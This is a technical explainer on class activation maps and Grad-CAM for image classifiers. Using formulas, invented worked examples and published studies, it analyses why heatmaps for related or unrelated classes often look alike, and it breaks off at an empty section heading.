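# Why class activation maps for related classes look alike: shared spatial features and class-specific channel weights

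## How a class activation map is computed

A class activation map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image a neural network uses as evidence for one class, such as "hen" or "barbell". Researchers use these maps to check what a classifier bases its answers on, for instance whether the label "brushing teeth" came from the toothbrush or from the bathroom behind it. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image classifier. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) covers later versions of the method, including those for transformers and other newer models, and cautions that a heatmap is an incomplete explanation of a network.

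The method produces a separate map of the same photograph for each class. Maps for similar classes, such as two species of blue bird, often highlight the same regions because of how the maps are computed.

### From the image to the class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each with a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. The network slides every filter across the layer's input and computes one number at each position. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a survey, describes this calculation as a weighted sum of the input patch at that position, with the filter's numbers as the weights, plus a constant, all passed through a non-linear function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A *channel* is a filter considered as a feature detector, and the grid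 of numbers it produces is its *feature map*. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input, so their channels can respond to larger and more complex patterns.

In one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues built, the last convolutional layer had 1,024 channels, each with a feature map of 14 × 14 cells. The network used these maps to score the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Global average pooling first reduces each map to its average activity, which discards all information about where in the image the activity occurred. A linear layer then computes a score for each class from the 1,024 averages, using that class's own list of 1,024 weights, its *class weight vector*. The layer multiplies each average by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, and the total is the class's *logit*. The softmax then converts the 1,000 logits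 into probabilities that add up to one.

The weights show which channels matter to which class. Zhou and colleagues ranked channels by weight and found that detectors of dog faces and body fur were important for "Lakeland terrier". In a second network, which they trained on scenes, detectors of sofas, tables and fireplaces were important for "living room". A dog-face detector could be useful for many other classes too.

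An earlier paper, *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013), proposed global average pooling for a network whose last layer produced one feature map per class. The average of each map went straight into the softmax. The linear layer in the networks of Zhou and colleagues instead lets all 1,000 classes use the same 1,024 feature maps.

### The formula

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the activity of channel $k$ at grid cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues simplify the network in two ways. They pool by adding up the cells of a feature map where the name of the operation promises an average; the two differ only by a constant factor (196 on a 14 × 14 grid), which the weights can absorb. They also drop the bias, a constant that a linear layer normally adds to each logit, because it has little or no effect on how well the network classifies. The logit of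 class $c$ is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

and the softmax gives the class the probability $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_d \exp(S_d)$, where $d$ runs over all classes. Since the order of addition makes no difference, one can sum over channels first and over cells second:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The inner sum assigns one number to each cell, and the grid of those numbers is the class activation map:

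$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The values of the map therefore add up exactly to the logit. A cell with the value 3 adds 3 to the class score, and a cell with a negative value lowers it. The map shows the position of each contribution, which pooling discards.

On the right-hand side of the formula, only the weights depend on the class $c$. The network computes its feature maps once per image, before a class is chosen, so the map for a different class uses the same 1,024 feature maps with a different set of 1,024 weights.

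In an invented example with two channels, two classes and a grid of four cells, class A has the channel weights 1 and 0.5, and class B has the weights 1 and −0.5.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map of channel 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature map of channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Map of class A | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Map of class B | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 4 |

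The logits are 8 and 4, so if these are the only two classes, the softmax gives A a probability of 98 percent. Yet both maps peak in cell 1 at the same value. The difference between the classes comes entirely from channel 2, which has zero activation in that cell.

### Grad-CAM

The formula needs a network in which pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps. Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to cut these off and retrain, at some cost: the error rate of VGGnet, a widely used classifier, rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent when only its first guess counted. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the channel weights from gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to one cell of a feature map measures how fast the logit rises as the activity in that cell rises. Grad-CAM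 averages this quantity over all $Z$ cells of the feature map,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}$$

and uses the result in place of the class weight:

$$L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

For a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the two methods agree. By the formula for $S_c$, a small increase in $f_k(x,y)$ at any cell changes the logit by $w_k^c$ times that increase. All $Z$ gradients therefore equal $w_k^c$, and so does their average. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the same result for pooling that takes a true average, except that a factor of $1/Z$ remains. That factor is the same for every channel and class, so rescaling the map for display removes it. The common ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families already end in global average pooling, so an argument about class weight vectors also applies to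 Grad-CAM at their last convolutional layer.

When several non-linear layers follow the feature maps, the gradients depend on the image as well as the class, so a class has no fixed weight vector for those maps. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k^c$ in this case as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. All classes still share the same feature maps.

### From the raw map to the picture

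The formula produces a *raw map*, a coarse grid of positive and negative numbers whose scale varies from image to image. Three further steps turn it into the *displayed map*, the heatmap that people look at.

1. **Clipping.** Negative values become zero. This is the ReLU in the Grad-CAM formula. Selvaraju and colleagues include it because they want only the features that speak for the class, and they expect negative areas to belong to other classes in the image. When they left the step out, the error of their maps in locating objects went up from about 60 to 75 percent.
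2. **Rescaling.** The values move to a range from 0 to 1. There is no standard way to do this, as Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, point out. One option is to divide by the largest value, $M / \max(M)$. Another, which they found to be the most frequent in work on locating objects, first subtracts the smallest value: $(M - \min(M)) / (\max(M) - \min(M))$.
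3. **Enlarging.** Interpolation stretches the grid to the size of the image, and software lays it over the photograph in colour.

Methods for scaling the raw map vary. Its smallest value is negative in most cases, according to Kim and colleagues, so clipping the map before subtracting the minimum changes the result. In the invented example, clipping the map of class B and dividing by its maximum gives 1, 0.38, 0 and 0. Subtracting the minimum without clipping gives 1, 0.55, 0.27 and 0, which puts some colour on cell 3, where neither channel is active. The scaling function in the Python library aitlas subtracts the minimum, divides by the new maximum and then resizes the map. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which uses the maps to find out whether classifiers rely on spurious cues, instead converts each value to the fraction of the class's evidence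 that falls on that location. All of these procedures discard the map's original scale and therefore the size of the logit.

Enlarging the map also assumes that each grid cell represents the pixels directly beneath it. *FAME* (2026) tested this on the 7 × 7 feature map of ResNet101 and found that cells draw on image areas that vary in size and coverage, with some drawing on large parts of the image. A bright patch on the enlarged map is therefore only a rough guide to which pixels produced it.

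### Dome and palace, grosbeak and Grandala

The formula does not guarantee that the maps of two classes will differ visibly. Zhou and colleagues drew maps of the network's five highest-ranked classes for a photograph whose correct label was "dome". The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. They took this variation between classes as a sign that the method "works as expected".

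"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" tested how well the maps locate objects. It compared a box drawn around the largest bright region of a map with a box that a person had drawn around the object. With five guesses allowed, its best system had an error rate of 37.1 percent, close to the 34.2 percent of an earlier network trained with such boxes. That is impressive for a network trained without them, but it is little evidence of how maps differ between classes, because the maps of two bird species can both cover the whole bird and both give a good box.

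Selvaraju and colleagues observed something similar in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The Grad-CAM map for each class covered the right animal and left out the other, and they called both CAM and Grad-CAM "highly class-discriminative". They criticized older methods that trace gradients back to individual pixels for producing nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog".

In both photographs, though, the evidence for the two classes is in different places, on two animals in one and on two distinct parts of a building in the other. A photograph of a single bird is a harder case. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) drew maps of a Blue Grosbeak image for the correct class and for Grandala, another blue bird, and the two maps were almost the same. The blue body raises both logits, and the species differ mainly in wing colour, which neither map brings out.

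Two classes are *related* if they look alike or lie close together in a taxonomy, such as the biological classification of species. Usually both are true, as with the herring gull and the California gull, which look much alike and belong to the same genus. But the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala look alike without being close relatives, since the first belongs to the cardinal family and the second to the thrushes. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane look different even though they are the same species. Some researchers instead select similar classes by the behaviour of the trained network. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose as a class's rivals those that the network most often confuses with it, and Zhang and colleagues point to pairs of classes with similar weight vectors. Similar weights cannot be part of the definition here, because one aim of this report is to find out whether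 related classes have them.

The same formula produces distinct maps for "dome" and "palace" but not for two birds that the classifier itself can tell apart. The relatedness of the classes may not fully explain this, because Williamson and colleagues report near-identical Grad-CAM maps for a network's first and second guesses even when the two classes have little to do with each other in meaning. They argue that the maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than those for "terrier" and "poodle", and they regard the near-identical maps as a failure of the method. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to how people read the maps. In their view, a map shows what raises the logit of one class, but people take it to show what distinguishes that class from its neighbours.

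## How much the maps overlap, and for which classes

Calling two maps "nearly identical" is a judgement by eye unless someone measures their similarity. Researchers have used several measures, which can give different results for the same pair of maps.

### Measures of overlap

Cosine similarity treats two raw maps as lists of numbers, one per grid cell. For classes $c$ and $d$ it is

$$\cos(M_c, M_d) = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)\, M_d(x,y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x,y} M_d(x,y)^2}}$$

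The cosine is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and −1 if one is the negative of the other. Multiplying a map by a positive number leaves the cosine unchanged, so it doesn't measure the size of the logits. Large values dominate the sum, so a strong peak in the same cell of both maps can outweigh many small differences elsewhere. In the previous section's invented example, the maps were (4, 2.5, 0, 1.5) for class A and (4, 1.5, 0, −1.5) for class B. Their cosine is 0.78, although the last cell counts for A and against B. Clipping the negative value to zero, as in the displayed map, raises the cosine to 0.93.

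A second measure takes the $k$ highest pixels of each map, $T_k(c)$ and $T_k(d)$, and computes the share that appears in both:

$$F_k = \frac{|T_k(c) \cap T_k(d)|}{k}$$

As a baseline, two random selections of 5 percent of the pixels would share 5 percent of their members on average. The score depends only on which pixels rank highest, so it ignores their values and signs and everything outside the selection. In the invented example, both maps have the same two highest cells, so the agreement for $k = 2$ is 1. If a map was enlarged from a grid of 7 × 7 cells, 5 percent of the image covers only about two and a half of those cells, and the score depends almost entirely on where the two maps peak. The score tends to rise with the size of the selection, as Williamson and colleagues found for their own method when they went from 5 to 10 and 15 percent.

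Intersection over union is the area where both maps exceed a threshold, divided by the area where at least one does. With a threshold at half of each map's maximum, class A keeps cells 1 and 2 and class B keeps only cell 1, so the score is 0.5. A different threshold can give a different score, and a small region inside a large one scores low even though both maps highlight the same place. For regions of equal size, the score equals $F/(2-F)$, so it adds no information beyond the share of top pixels, $F$. An agreement of 50 percent then gives an intersection over union of one third.

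The overlap of this one pair of maps is 0.78, 0.93, 1 or 0.5, depending on the measure. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists more measures, including rank correlation and SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) used overlap rates and two kinds of correlation to compare the maps of differently trained networks, rather than maps for different classes. Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues point out in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) that there is no consensus on how to compare heatmaps.

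Low overlap doesn't prove that a method is good either, since a method that added random noise to each map would score very well. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of visual explanations for time series, warns that a method that captures the model badly can distort the score. It also says that when maps do not change with the class, the map may be misleading or the classifier may have failed to learn the right features for those classes.

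### Blue Grosbeak and Grandala

The two blue birds of the previous section show that an accurate classifier can still produce maps that look the same for different classes. Zhang and colleagues trained a single linear layer to name the classes from the output of CLIP's image encoder, which they left unchanged. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text. The classifier was right 95.3 percent of the time on Birds-525, one of their collections of bird photographs, yet the Grad-CAM maps of the Blue Grosbeak photograph were "nearly identical" for the two species.

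Two classes can have maps that look identical even when the model gives one a much higher probability. Suppose that every cell of the Grandala map were 0.8 times the corresponding cell of the Blue Grosbeak map. If the logit for Blue Grosbeak is 15, the logit for Grandala is 12, and the softmax makes Blue Grosbeak $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable. The cosine similarity of the raw maps would still be 1, and the maps would look identical after rescaling. Real maps will also differ in pattern, but the difference that determines the prediction can be small compared with what the maps have in common.

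Zhang and colleagues give no overlap score for the pair. Their example is one photograph, chosen to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

### Maps for the network's two best guesses

Williamson and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They took four trained networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large) and sampled 1,000 validation images for each, keeping only images the network classified correctly. For each image, they drew maps for the two highest-scoring classes and computed the agreement between the top 5 percent of pixels in each map.

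They did this with five existing methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. All five combine feature maps into a heatmap and differ mainly in how they weight the maps. ScoreCAM, for example, masks the image with each feature map and measures how much the class score changes. The sixth method was their own, CASE, which removes from a class's gradient the part it shares with rival classes.

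Williamson and colleagues used a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with the null hypothesis that the median agreement is at least 50 percent. The test subtracts 50 percent from each image's agreement, ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the negative differences with those of the positive ones. If the p-value was below 0.05, they took this as evidence that the median is under 50 percent and called the maps class-distinct. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet. DenseNet has two columns because they repeated its test at a second layer.

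| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| AblationCAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

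The five existing methods pass in 10 of 20 cases when DenseNet is evaluated at its last convolution. Five of those passes are on DenseNet, the only network on which Grad-CAM passes.

A p-value of 1 does not mean 100 percent overlap, because a p-value does not measure the size of an overlap. It depends on how consistently the scores fall on one side of 50 percent, and with many images even a small imbalance can push it close to 0 or 1. In the simpler sign test, which only counts the images on each side, the p-value for the same hypothesis would be about 0.999 if 550 of 1,000 images had an agreement above 50 percent, and about 0.001 if 450 did. The typical overlap could be nearly the same in both cases.

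In a one-sided test, a p-value close to 1 means that the same test in the opposite direction would give a value close to 0. The median agreement for Grad-CAM on ResNet and VGG is therefore very probably above 50 percent, which is ten times the overlap expected from random selections, but the test doesn't show whether it is 55 percent or 95. For Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, the p-value of 0.87 doesn't establish whether the median is above or below 50 percent.

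The paper's appendix shows the agreement scores as histograms with 5-percentage-point bins, and its text gives no medians. The text describes the ResNet distributions as "often centered near or above the 50% threshold" and reports substantial overlap above the threshold for most methods on VGG. At a score near 50 percent, about half of one map's strongest pixels are not among the other's. That is a lot of overlap, but it is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of the maps as "nearly identical", at least for the typical image.

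The measure can also err in the other direction, as it does with ScoreCAM. ScoreCAM passes the test on ResNet with a p-value below 0.0001, but in the paper's own pictures from a ResNet, its maps for the two classes are often "visually identical or absent". Absent maps may partly explain why it passes, because a map with no positive values has no meaningful top 5 percent, and an arbitrary selection of pixels will share little with any other map.

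The test does not separate related classes from unrelated ones, which is its largest gap. A network's second-ranked class usually looks like its first. The three pairs pictured in the paper are two birds (water ouzel and oystercatcher), two lizards (green lizard and American chameleon) and two landscapes (valley and cliff). Williamson and colleagues write that the overlap persists for classes that differ in meaning, but the published p-values pool all pairs, so they are mostly evidence about overlap between classes that look alike.

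### DenseNet at two layers

DenseNet is the exception in the table, but only at its last convolution. When Williamson and colleagues tested the final normalisation layer instead, which rescales the feature maps shortly before pooling, every existing method except ScoreCAM failed. At the last convolution, all methods passed each of the five times they retrained DenseNet-201 from different random starts on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

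They attribute the difference to sparsity. They counted a channel as active if its average over the image exceeded 0.001, and found fewer than 20 active channels per class at the last convolution and around 1,050 at the normalisation layer. In their view, the convolution has a few highly selective features for each class, while the normalisation layer mixes in so many others that the maps become alike.

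The design of the network makes these counts hard to compare. A DenseNet consists of blocks in which every layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers and adds a few of its own. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced the design, and each layer of its ImageNet networks adds 32 feature maps. The last convolution therefore has 32 channels, whatever the network has learned. The number at the normalisation layer follows from a formula in the extended version of the paper, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), which adds 32 channels for each layer in the block to the number that enter it. The last block of DenseNet-201 starts with 896 channels and has 32 layers, so the normalisation layer has $896 + 32 \times 32 = 1{,}920$ channels.

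The contrast largely disappears when the active channels are counted as a share of those available. Twenty of 32 is 63 percent, and 1,050 of 1,920 is 55 percent. "Fewer than 20" is an upper limit, so the convolution may still be somewhat sparser. The comparison with ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt, where Williamson and colleagues counted several hundred active channels, has the same flaw, because a layer with 32 channels cannot have that many.

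Other explanations are at least as plausible. The classifier pools and weights all 1,920 feature maps, but a map drawn from the last convolution covers only 32 of them, under 2 percent. Most of the evidence that two classes share may lie in the other 1,888. Depth could matter too. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, found that features are less class-specific closer to the input, and nearly half of the channels at the normalisation layer come from earlier blocks. Repeating the test with 32 channels drawn at random from the normalisation layer would help to decide between these explanations. If those maps were also distinct, the small number of channels would be enough to explain the result.

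The normalisation layer is the fairer choice for comparing networks, because its feature maps are the ones the classifier uses. With that layer, Grad-CAM fails the test on all four networks, including DenseNet.

### A husky and a flute

Maps of unrelated classes on the same image may overlap as much as maps of related classes, so relatedness may not explain the overlap. In the best-known example, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Rudin's point is that such a map shows where the network is looking but not what it does with that part of the image.

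The figure is weak evidence about class activation maps because it is a single image, and its label, "attention maps", identifies neither the method nor the network. Rudin explains the similarity by saying that heatmaps tend to highlight edges, which are the same for every class. This explanation fits pixel-level methods better than it fits a map that starts as a coarse grid. Rudin's complaint about publishing habits applies more widely. Papers tend to show a map only for the correct class, so readers can't notice that the map for a wrong class looks the same.

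Some methods do fail in the way Rudin describes. One is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied it to VGG16 with an image of a zebra and an elephant. The heatmaps for the two classes were the same, and each covered both animals. Related features cannot fully explain this, because each map also marks the wrong animal. In the similar photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's map for each class marked the correct animal.

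Rebuffi and colleagues measured the same thing across several methods and 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. For each image, they used VGG16 to draw maps for the most likely and least likely of the 1,000 classes, such as Cardigan Welsh corgi and black widow spider. They then computed the rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both. For guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, two methods that trace signals back through the network by modified rules, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tested. For Grad-CAM it was negative, meaning that places that ranked high for the most likely class tended to rank low for the least likely one.

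This is the strongest evidence that Grad-CAM can separate classes that are far apart, but the choice of class favours that result. The least likely class has the lowest logit. In a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer, the raw map adds up to the logit, so a very low logit requires large negative values somewhere, and they can only lie where channels are active. VGG16 has further layers in between, but the tendency should be similar. For a photograph of a husky, an unrelated class such as flute may have a middling score, neither second nor last, and the experiment did not test classes like that.

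### Overlap and class distance

A better study would compare the correct class's map with those of all other classes and check whether overlap falls steadily as the classes become less closely related. No study appears to have done this for class activation maps. Perotti and colleagues did it for three other methods, prompted by the husky and flute example. They started from the premise that two heatmaps should be similar in proportion to how close their classes are in a taxonomy.

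The study used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five, such as trees, which includes maple and oak. For each of the 10,000 test images, it compared the heatmap for every class with the heatmap for the true class, using four measures of difference. Across four networks and three heatmap methods, this came to 48 million comparisons. The three methods, Saliency, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, all use gradients to assign importance to individual pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

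An ordinary classifier learns from labels that treat every wrong answer as equally wrong. Perotti and colleagues trained another network with labels that gave partial credit to nearby classes in the taxonomy. Its heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient differed visibly more for classes in different groups than for classes in the same group. A third network, trained with the taxonomy in another way, showed almost no such effect. The ordinary classifier showed some relation between taxonomic distance and heatmap difference, which Perotti and colleagues attribute to the visual similarity of related classes. With a finer taxonomy of five levels, the partial-credit network produced clearly different heatmaps only for the most distant classes, and distances one to four hardly mattered.

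Perotti and colleagues present these results as plots without summary numbers, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. With the same heatmap method, overlap changed when the network had learned something different about its classes. The method also mattered when the network stayed the same, since Saliency showed no relation to class distance on any of the four networks. Overlap can evidently come from either the network or the method, but how much each contributes for class activation maps has not yet been measured.

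### Two readings of the overlap

Zhang and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of evidence that classes share. Their argument can be set out as follows.

1. A raw map gives the amount that each grid cell adds to the logit of a class.
2. Related classes have visible features in common, and the network counts the same channels in favour of both.
3. In a typical image these common features add more to the two logits than the features that differ.
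4. The maps of related classes are therefore high in the same cells, because that is where the network finds its evidence for both.

The argument for a failure of the method, which is close to the position of Williamson and colleagues, runs differently.

1. A map that explains why a network chose a class should change when the class changes, and it should change more for an unrelated class.
2. The network can tell apart classes whose maps overlap, so its computation contains a difference that a map could show.
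3. The maps overlap heavily even when the classes have nothing to do with each other.
4. The overlap is therefore a product of the method, and the map does not explain the choice.

The two explanations for overlap predict different results for unrelated classes. If overlap reflects shared evidence, the channels that respond to a husky's face and fur should have small or negative weights for "transverse flute". The raw flute map should then be low or negative on the dog, and it should overlap with the husky map less than another dog breed's map does. If the method cannot tell classes apart, the flute map should overlap with the husky map about as much as the other breed's map does.

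For networks that end in pooling and a linear layer, the first premise of the shared-evidence argument follows from the formula. The second and third premises are claims about what networks learn, and the grosbeak photograph illustrates them but doesn't establish how often they hold. The argument that the method fails is weakest at its third premise. Rudin's figure comes from an unnamed method, the p-values of Williamson and colleagues mostly concern lookalikes, and the negative correlations of Rebuffi and colleagues are evidence against the premise, though only for the most extreme pairs. Zhang and colleagues would also reject the first premise of the failure argument, since they see the map as an explanation of a logit, not of the choice between classes.

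High overlap between the maps of unrelated classes would not by itself show why maps for related classes look alike. In a photograph of a single dog, most of the strong channel activity is on the dog. An unrelated class with a high logit must get most of its support there too, even if it uses different channels. If its logit is low, rescaling can turn a few weak positive cells into a bright patch on the displayed map. A fair test would use raw maps and compare a related class with an unrelated one that has about the same logit on the same image.

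## Three sources of overlap: similar weights, channels active in the same place, and the display

Two classes can have overlapping maps because their weights are similar, because different channels are active in the same cells, or because the processing between the raw map and the displayed map removes the differences. For raw maps in a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, algebra separates the contribution of the weights from that of the image.

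### The overlap as a formula

Subtracting the map of class $d$ from the map of class $c$ leaves a sum over the same feature maps, with the differences between the weights in place of the weights:

$$M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y) = \sum_k (w_k^c - w_k^d)\, f_k(x,y)$$

A channel adds to this difference only if its weights for the two classes differ and it is active in the image. A channel that detects a wing mark may separate two species perfectly, but it adds nothing in a photograph where the wing isn't visible.

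The overlap itself comes from multiplying the two maps cell by cell and adding up the products, which gives the numerator of the cosine similarity. Writing out both maps and changing the order of summation gives

$$\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)\, M_d(x,y) = \sum_k \sum_l w_k^c\, w_l^d\, G_{kl} = w_c^\top G\, w_d, \qquad G_{kl} = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\, f_l(x,y)$$

where $w_c$ and $w_d$ are the class weight vectors. $G$ is a square table with one row and one column for each channel. The diagonal entry $G_{kk}$ adds up the squared activity of channel $k$, so it measures how strongly the channel responds to the image. The entry $G_{kl}$ for two different channels is zero if they are never active in the same cell and large if they are both strong in the same places. Channels of the latter sort are *co-located*. If the feature maps come out of a ReLU, they have no negative values, and neither does $G$.

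Dividing by the lengths of the two maps gives the full cosine:

$$\cos(M_c, M_d) = \frac{w_c^\top G\, w_d}{\sqrt{w_c^\top G\, w_c}\,\sqrt{w_d^\top G\, w_d}}$$

$G$ depends only on the feature maps, so it varies from image to image, while each class's weight vector stays the same. If all channels were equally strong and no two were active in the same cell, $G$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix. The cosine of the maps would then equal the cosine of the weights, so only similar weights could make two maps alike. In real images, however, some channels respond much more strongly than others, and many respond to the same object.

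Some differences between weights have no effect on the map. The rank of $G$, which is the number of independent patterns among the feature maps, can't exceed the number of grid cells. Zhou and colleagues' 1,024-channel network had 196 cells, so for any one image, a class weight vector could change in at least 828 independent directions without changing the class's map or logit.

### A bird in four cells

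An invented example shows how the strength of a shared channel affects the overlap. The grid has four cells, covering a bird's head, body and wing, and the background. Channel 1 might detect blue plumage, channel 2 a mark on the wing and channel 3 leaves. The weights for these channels are 1, 0.5 and 0 in class P, and 1, −0.5 and 0 in class Q.

| | Head | Body | Wing | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
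| Feature map of channel 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Feature map of channel 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature map of channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Map of class P | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Map of class Q | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

The cosine of the two weight vectors is $(1 - 0.25)/1.25 = 0.60$, but the cosine of the two maps is 0.85, mostly because the classes agree on the strongest channel. In $G$, channel 1 has a strength of 24 and channel 2 a strength of 9, so agreement on channel 1 raises the maps' cosine much more than disagreement on channel 2 lowers it. Channels 1 and 2 are also both active in the wing cell, which gives the entry $G_{12} = 6$, but setting that entry to zero would lower the maps' cosine only to 0.83.

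The maps differ only in the wing cell, by 3, which is also the gap between the logits. If P and Q are the only classes, this gap gives P a probability of 95 percent, even though both maps peak on the body at the same value.

With the same weights, the overlap can be very different in other photographs of the same bird. If the wing is out of sight and channel 2 is zero everywhere, both maps are (2, 4, 2, 0) and their cosine is 1. The logits are also equal, so the network can't distinguish the two species in that photograph. In a close-up of the wing, channel 1 might be (0, 1, 2, 0) and channel 2 (0, 0, 8, 0). The maps are then (0, 1, 6, 0) and (0, 1, −2, 0), and their cosine is −0.81.

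Two classes whose weight vectors have a cosine of 0.60 can therefore have maps that overlap completely or are nearly opposite. Two maps are guaranteed to match on every image only if their weight vectors are identical. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-identical maps of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala to similar class weights, a claim that anyone with the trained classifier's weights can check without a photograph. Part of any such similarity may be meaningless, because adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same pattern to every map and leaves the probabilities unchanged, as *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows.

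### Different channels in the same place

Two maps can also look identical once scaled for display when the classes use different channels. Suppose that the bird image has a fourth channel with the feature map (1, 2, 1, 0), which might detect a rounded outline. Class R has a weight of 1 for channel 1, class S has a weight of 1 for channel 4, and all their other weights are zero. Their weight vectors are orthogonal, with a cosine of 0. The map of R is (2, 4, 2, 0) and the map of S is (1, 2, 1, 0), but dividing each by its maximum gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0).

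The maps for R and S overlap because one class gets its support from plumage and the other from an outline, and both features are on the bird. Nothing in this example makes the two classes related. The maps correctly show where the support lies, but not which channels supply it. In another photograph, with blue plumage in one corner and a round stone in the opposite corner, the two classes' maps would share no cells.

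The extreme case is an image in which every feature map is a multiple of one pattern $v$, so that $f_k(x,y) = a_k\, v(x,y)$, where $a_k$ is the strength of channel $k$. $G$ then has rank one, and the map of any class is

$$M_c(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k w_k^c\, a_k\Big)\, v(x,y)$$

The class determines only the number in brackets. Adding up the cells shows that this number is proportional to the logit, so every class with a positive logit has the same displayed map, and every class with a negative logit has the same pattern with its sign reversed. The network can still classify such an image confidently, because the softmax depends on the logits, which can be far apart.

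A photograph of one centred object should come closest to this case, because most of the active channels are active on the object and quiet elsewhere, whatever they detect. A photograph of a cat and a dog has at least two patterns, since the detectors for the two animals are active in different cells. This fits the fact that Grad-CAM separated the classes in the photograph of the two animals but not in the photograph of a single grosbeak. The grosbeak photograph alone is therefore not enough to show that the two species have similar weights, because two orthogonal weight vectors could have produced much the same pair of heatmaps.

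Binder, Weber and colleagues make a related argument about explanation methods in general in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). If the lower layers of a network do not respond to some part of an image, the upper layers' output cannot depend on that part, so a faithful heatmap should leave it blank whatever the upper layers are. For class activation maps this follows from the formula, because a cell where every channel is zero is zero in every class's map.

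Their experiment kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and replaced the parameters from layer 12 upwards with random numbers. They drew heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation before and after the change. Facial features and the outline of a fish stood out both times, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed blank. A heatmap of the summed activity at layer 12, which doesn't depend on any class, already had much of the same structure. The demonstration used only a few images and a method other than class activation mapping, but it shows how much of a heatmap's layout the lower layers can determine.

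The rank-one case also predicts that a class with a very low logit should have the shared pattern in reverse, negative on the object and higher around it. *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019) reports this for the class with the lowest probability, whose map highlights the background or suppresses the whole object. The effect was regular enough that the study combined maps from the top and bottom of the class ranking to locate objects.

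*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) compared maps for the most and least likely classes on two datasets and two networks, and found that correlations for Grad-CAM were close to zero or negative. For methods that mask parts of the image, the two maps highlighted complementary regions. Like the negative correlations of Rebuffi and colleagues, these results show that classes do not all have the same displayed map. The maps could still share a pattern that is positive for one class and negative for the other. Correlations near zero are harder to explain this way, but Grad-CAM clips negative values, which removes most of a reversed pattern before the comparison.

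### A map without a class

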